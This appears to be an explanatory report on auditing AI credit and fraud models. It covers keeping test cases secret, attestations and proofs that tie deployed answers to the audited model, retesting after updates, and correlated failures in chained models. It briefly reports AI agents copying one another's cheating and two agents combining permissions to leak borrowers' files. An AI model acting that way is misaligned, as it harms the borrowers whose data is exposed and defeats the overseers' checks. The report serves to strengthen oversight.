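An auditor who reuses one set of cases needs about 14,200 to keep the 2-point margin through 20 versions, while a fresh set of 6,600 for each version would take 132,000. Reuse works only if the auditor can keep the cases secret. An enclave can do this, as one did for AVERI's prompts in the double-blind pilot. In Luck and colleagues' procedure, the auditor sends the cases to the vendor for the proof, so the auditor can use them only once.

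If an overseer has only 200 confidential questions, a score of 90% is compatible with a true accuracy below 80%, even the first time it uses them. The overseer should test early versions with public or invented questions and save the confidential ones for the version the vendor intends to release. A single dangerous answer is still very informative, because it proves that the model can give one, but the overseer shouldn't certify a precise rate.

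Adding random noise to the reported scores also makes a test set last longer. *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) reports that n cases can support about n² questions that build on earlier answers if the answers include randomness. Without randomness, a determined questioner can force errors after roughly n questions. These results describe how the limit grows with the size of the test, so they don't mean that 200 cases can safely answer 40,000 questions.

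### Tying each answer to the tested model

The vendor may have a commercial reason to swap models after the test, an incentive Bucknall and colleagues warn about. It might pass the audit with a cautious version, then supply the bank with a cheaper or more profitable one.

Labelling each answer with a model's hash doesn't prove that the model produced it. *Who Audits the Auditor?* (2026), which describes a fraud-detection system, points out that a compromised server could run a different model and still sign its answers. The bank needs evidence that links the hash to the calculation.

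The commitment from the audit can link the audited model to the deployed one if the auditor signs it and the vendor proves that each later decision came from the committed model. An enclave's signed reports can also provide this link. *KNOX* (2026) describes attestations that combine a hash of the weights with the input and output of each call, so that nobody can replace a model in a chain without being detected.

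Proving a random sample of answers takes less work than proving all of them. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), a language-model provider commits to a reference model. With each answer, it also returns a commitment to some of the numbers used to produce it. The auditor then picks answers at random for the provider to prove, and the provider can't change the numbers after learning which answers the auditor picked. It has to store about one kilobyte per token.

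If the vendor offers neither proofs nor attestations, the auditor can only look for changes in behaviour. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual replies that would be unusual for the advertised language model, which can reveal that a provider sends some requests to a cheaper one. A credit model is easier to check because it normally gives the same decision on the same application. The auditor could record its decisions on a few hundred invented applications during the test, then slip some of them into the bank's ordinary traffic. A different decision would show that something had changed, but the model could also change without affecting any of these decisions.

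Attestation provides less assurance when a model's answers vary randomly from run to run. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) explains that attestation can link an answer to a particular system without showing that the system would give the same answer again. A company could therefore ask its model the same question ten times and release the reply it liked best, with a valid attestation. To prevent this, the attested program would have to log every attempt.

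*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to oversee AI models in use and found that 15 rely on technology that major providers already run. But treating those 15 as ready to use assumes that the company cooperates, and none of the 20 was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. The bank's vendor is much less powerful than a state, and it would risk losing its customers if they caught it evading oversight.

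### When an update needs a new test

Once the vendor changes the weights, the old certificate no longer applies. The new version may be just as good, but the earlier test provides no direct evidence of that.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) proposes a public list of approved hashes for the model, its instructions, the scoring rules and the software that runs it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) would add the settings that filter or steer a model's answers, with a signed log of every change. For the credit model, the list should include the cut-off score and the program that prepares applicants' details.

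A sensible rule is to require a new test after any change that can alter a decision. Changing the cut-off would need a new test, even though it is a single number, while moving the same software to another server would need only a new attestation.

A recession or a new type of loan can change who applies, making an accurate model inaccurate even though the model and every hash stay the same. The Federal Reserve guidance therefore recommends continued monitoring as products, clients and market conditions change, and further analysis before a bank uses a model for a new purpose. The certificate should have an expiry date and list the loan types it covers.

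### Two certified models that fail together

The bank's case shows why certifying each model separately doesn't certify the whole chain. Suppose the credit model subtracts the fraud score from a repayment score and approves anyone with at least 40 points. A creditworthy borrower with a repayment score of 65 and a fraud score of 20 gets 45 points and is approved. After the bank retrains its fraud model, the same borrower's fraud score rises to 30, so the total falls to 35 and the loan is refused.

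Both models may have valid certificates even though the credit model now receives applications unlike the ones it was tested on, which had the old fraud scores. The new fraud model was retested and passed because it catches as much fraud as before. The credit model hasn't changed, and every decision carries a proof that the tested version made it.

Retraining the credit model on the new scores would probably help, but it might not. *Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2021) studied a self-driving car system in which one model estimated distances and another used them to detect cars. An improved distance model cut average error from 1.28 to 1.21, but the car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100, even after retraining. The new distance model was better at close range but worse far away, where most of the cars were. A new fraud model could likewise be better on average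 but worse for the applicants whose loans depend on it most.

Adding a second model as a safeguard may achieve less than the certificates suggest. If two models each miss 10% of bad applications and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% will get past both. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the assumption of unrelated mistakes in 18,000 tasks that one AI agent handed to another. When both agents ran on the same model, they failed together in 90% of the tasks in which either failed. At that rate, about 9.5% of bad applications would get past both models in the example. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap. Two credit models trained on the same bureau's records might also share mistakes, so the auditor should measure how often they fail together.

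Combining agents can also create new abilities. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents may together reach a forbidden goal that neither can reach alone. For example, if one agent can read borrowers' files but not send messages, and another can send messages but not read files, together they could leak the files. The proof shows that checking each agent separately can't rule this out, but it doesn't show how often it happens. Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied one another's cheating, are another reason to test agents as a group.

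Separate certificates can still support a conclusion about the whole chain if they use the same definition of equivalence where one part hands over to the next. *GenOS* (2026), which deals with AI systems that write code, shows how to join such certificates by adding up their possible errors. Suppose the bank certifies that an update moves the fraud score by no more than 2 points for 99% of honest applicants, and the vendor certifies that a shift of up to 2 points leaves the credit decision unchanged for 98% of them. Together, the certificates show that the update changes the decision for at most 3% of honest applicants. If each certificate has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 2%. The bank's 10-point shift would have failed the bank's 2-point limit before it affected any borrower.

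The auditor should also test the two models together whenever either changes, and name both versions in the certificate. It can start by submitting the bank's current applications twice, once with the old fraud scores and once with the new. This doesn't require repayment results. If almost no decisions change, the earlier accuracy test is still a good guide for those applicants. If many change, the auditor needs fresh cases with known repayments to find out which version was right.
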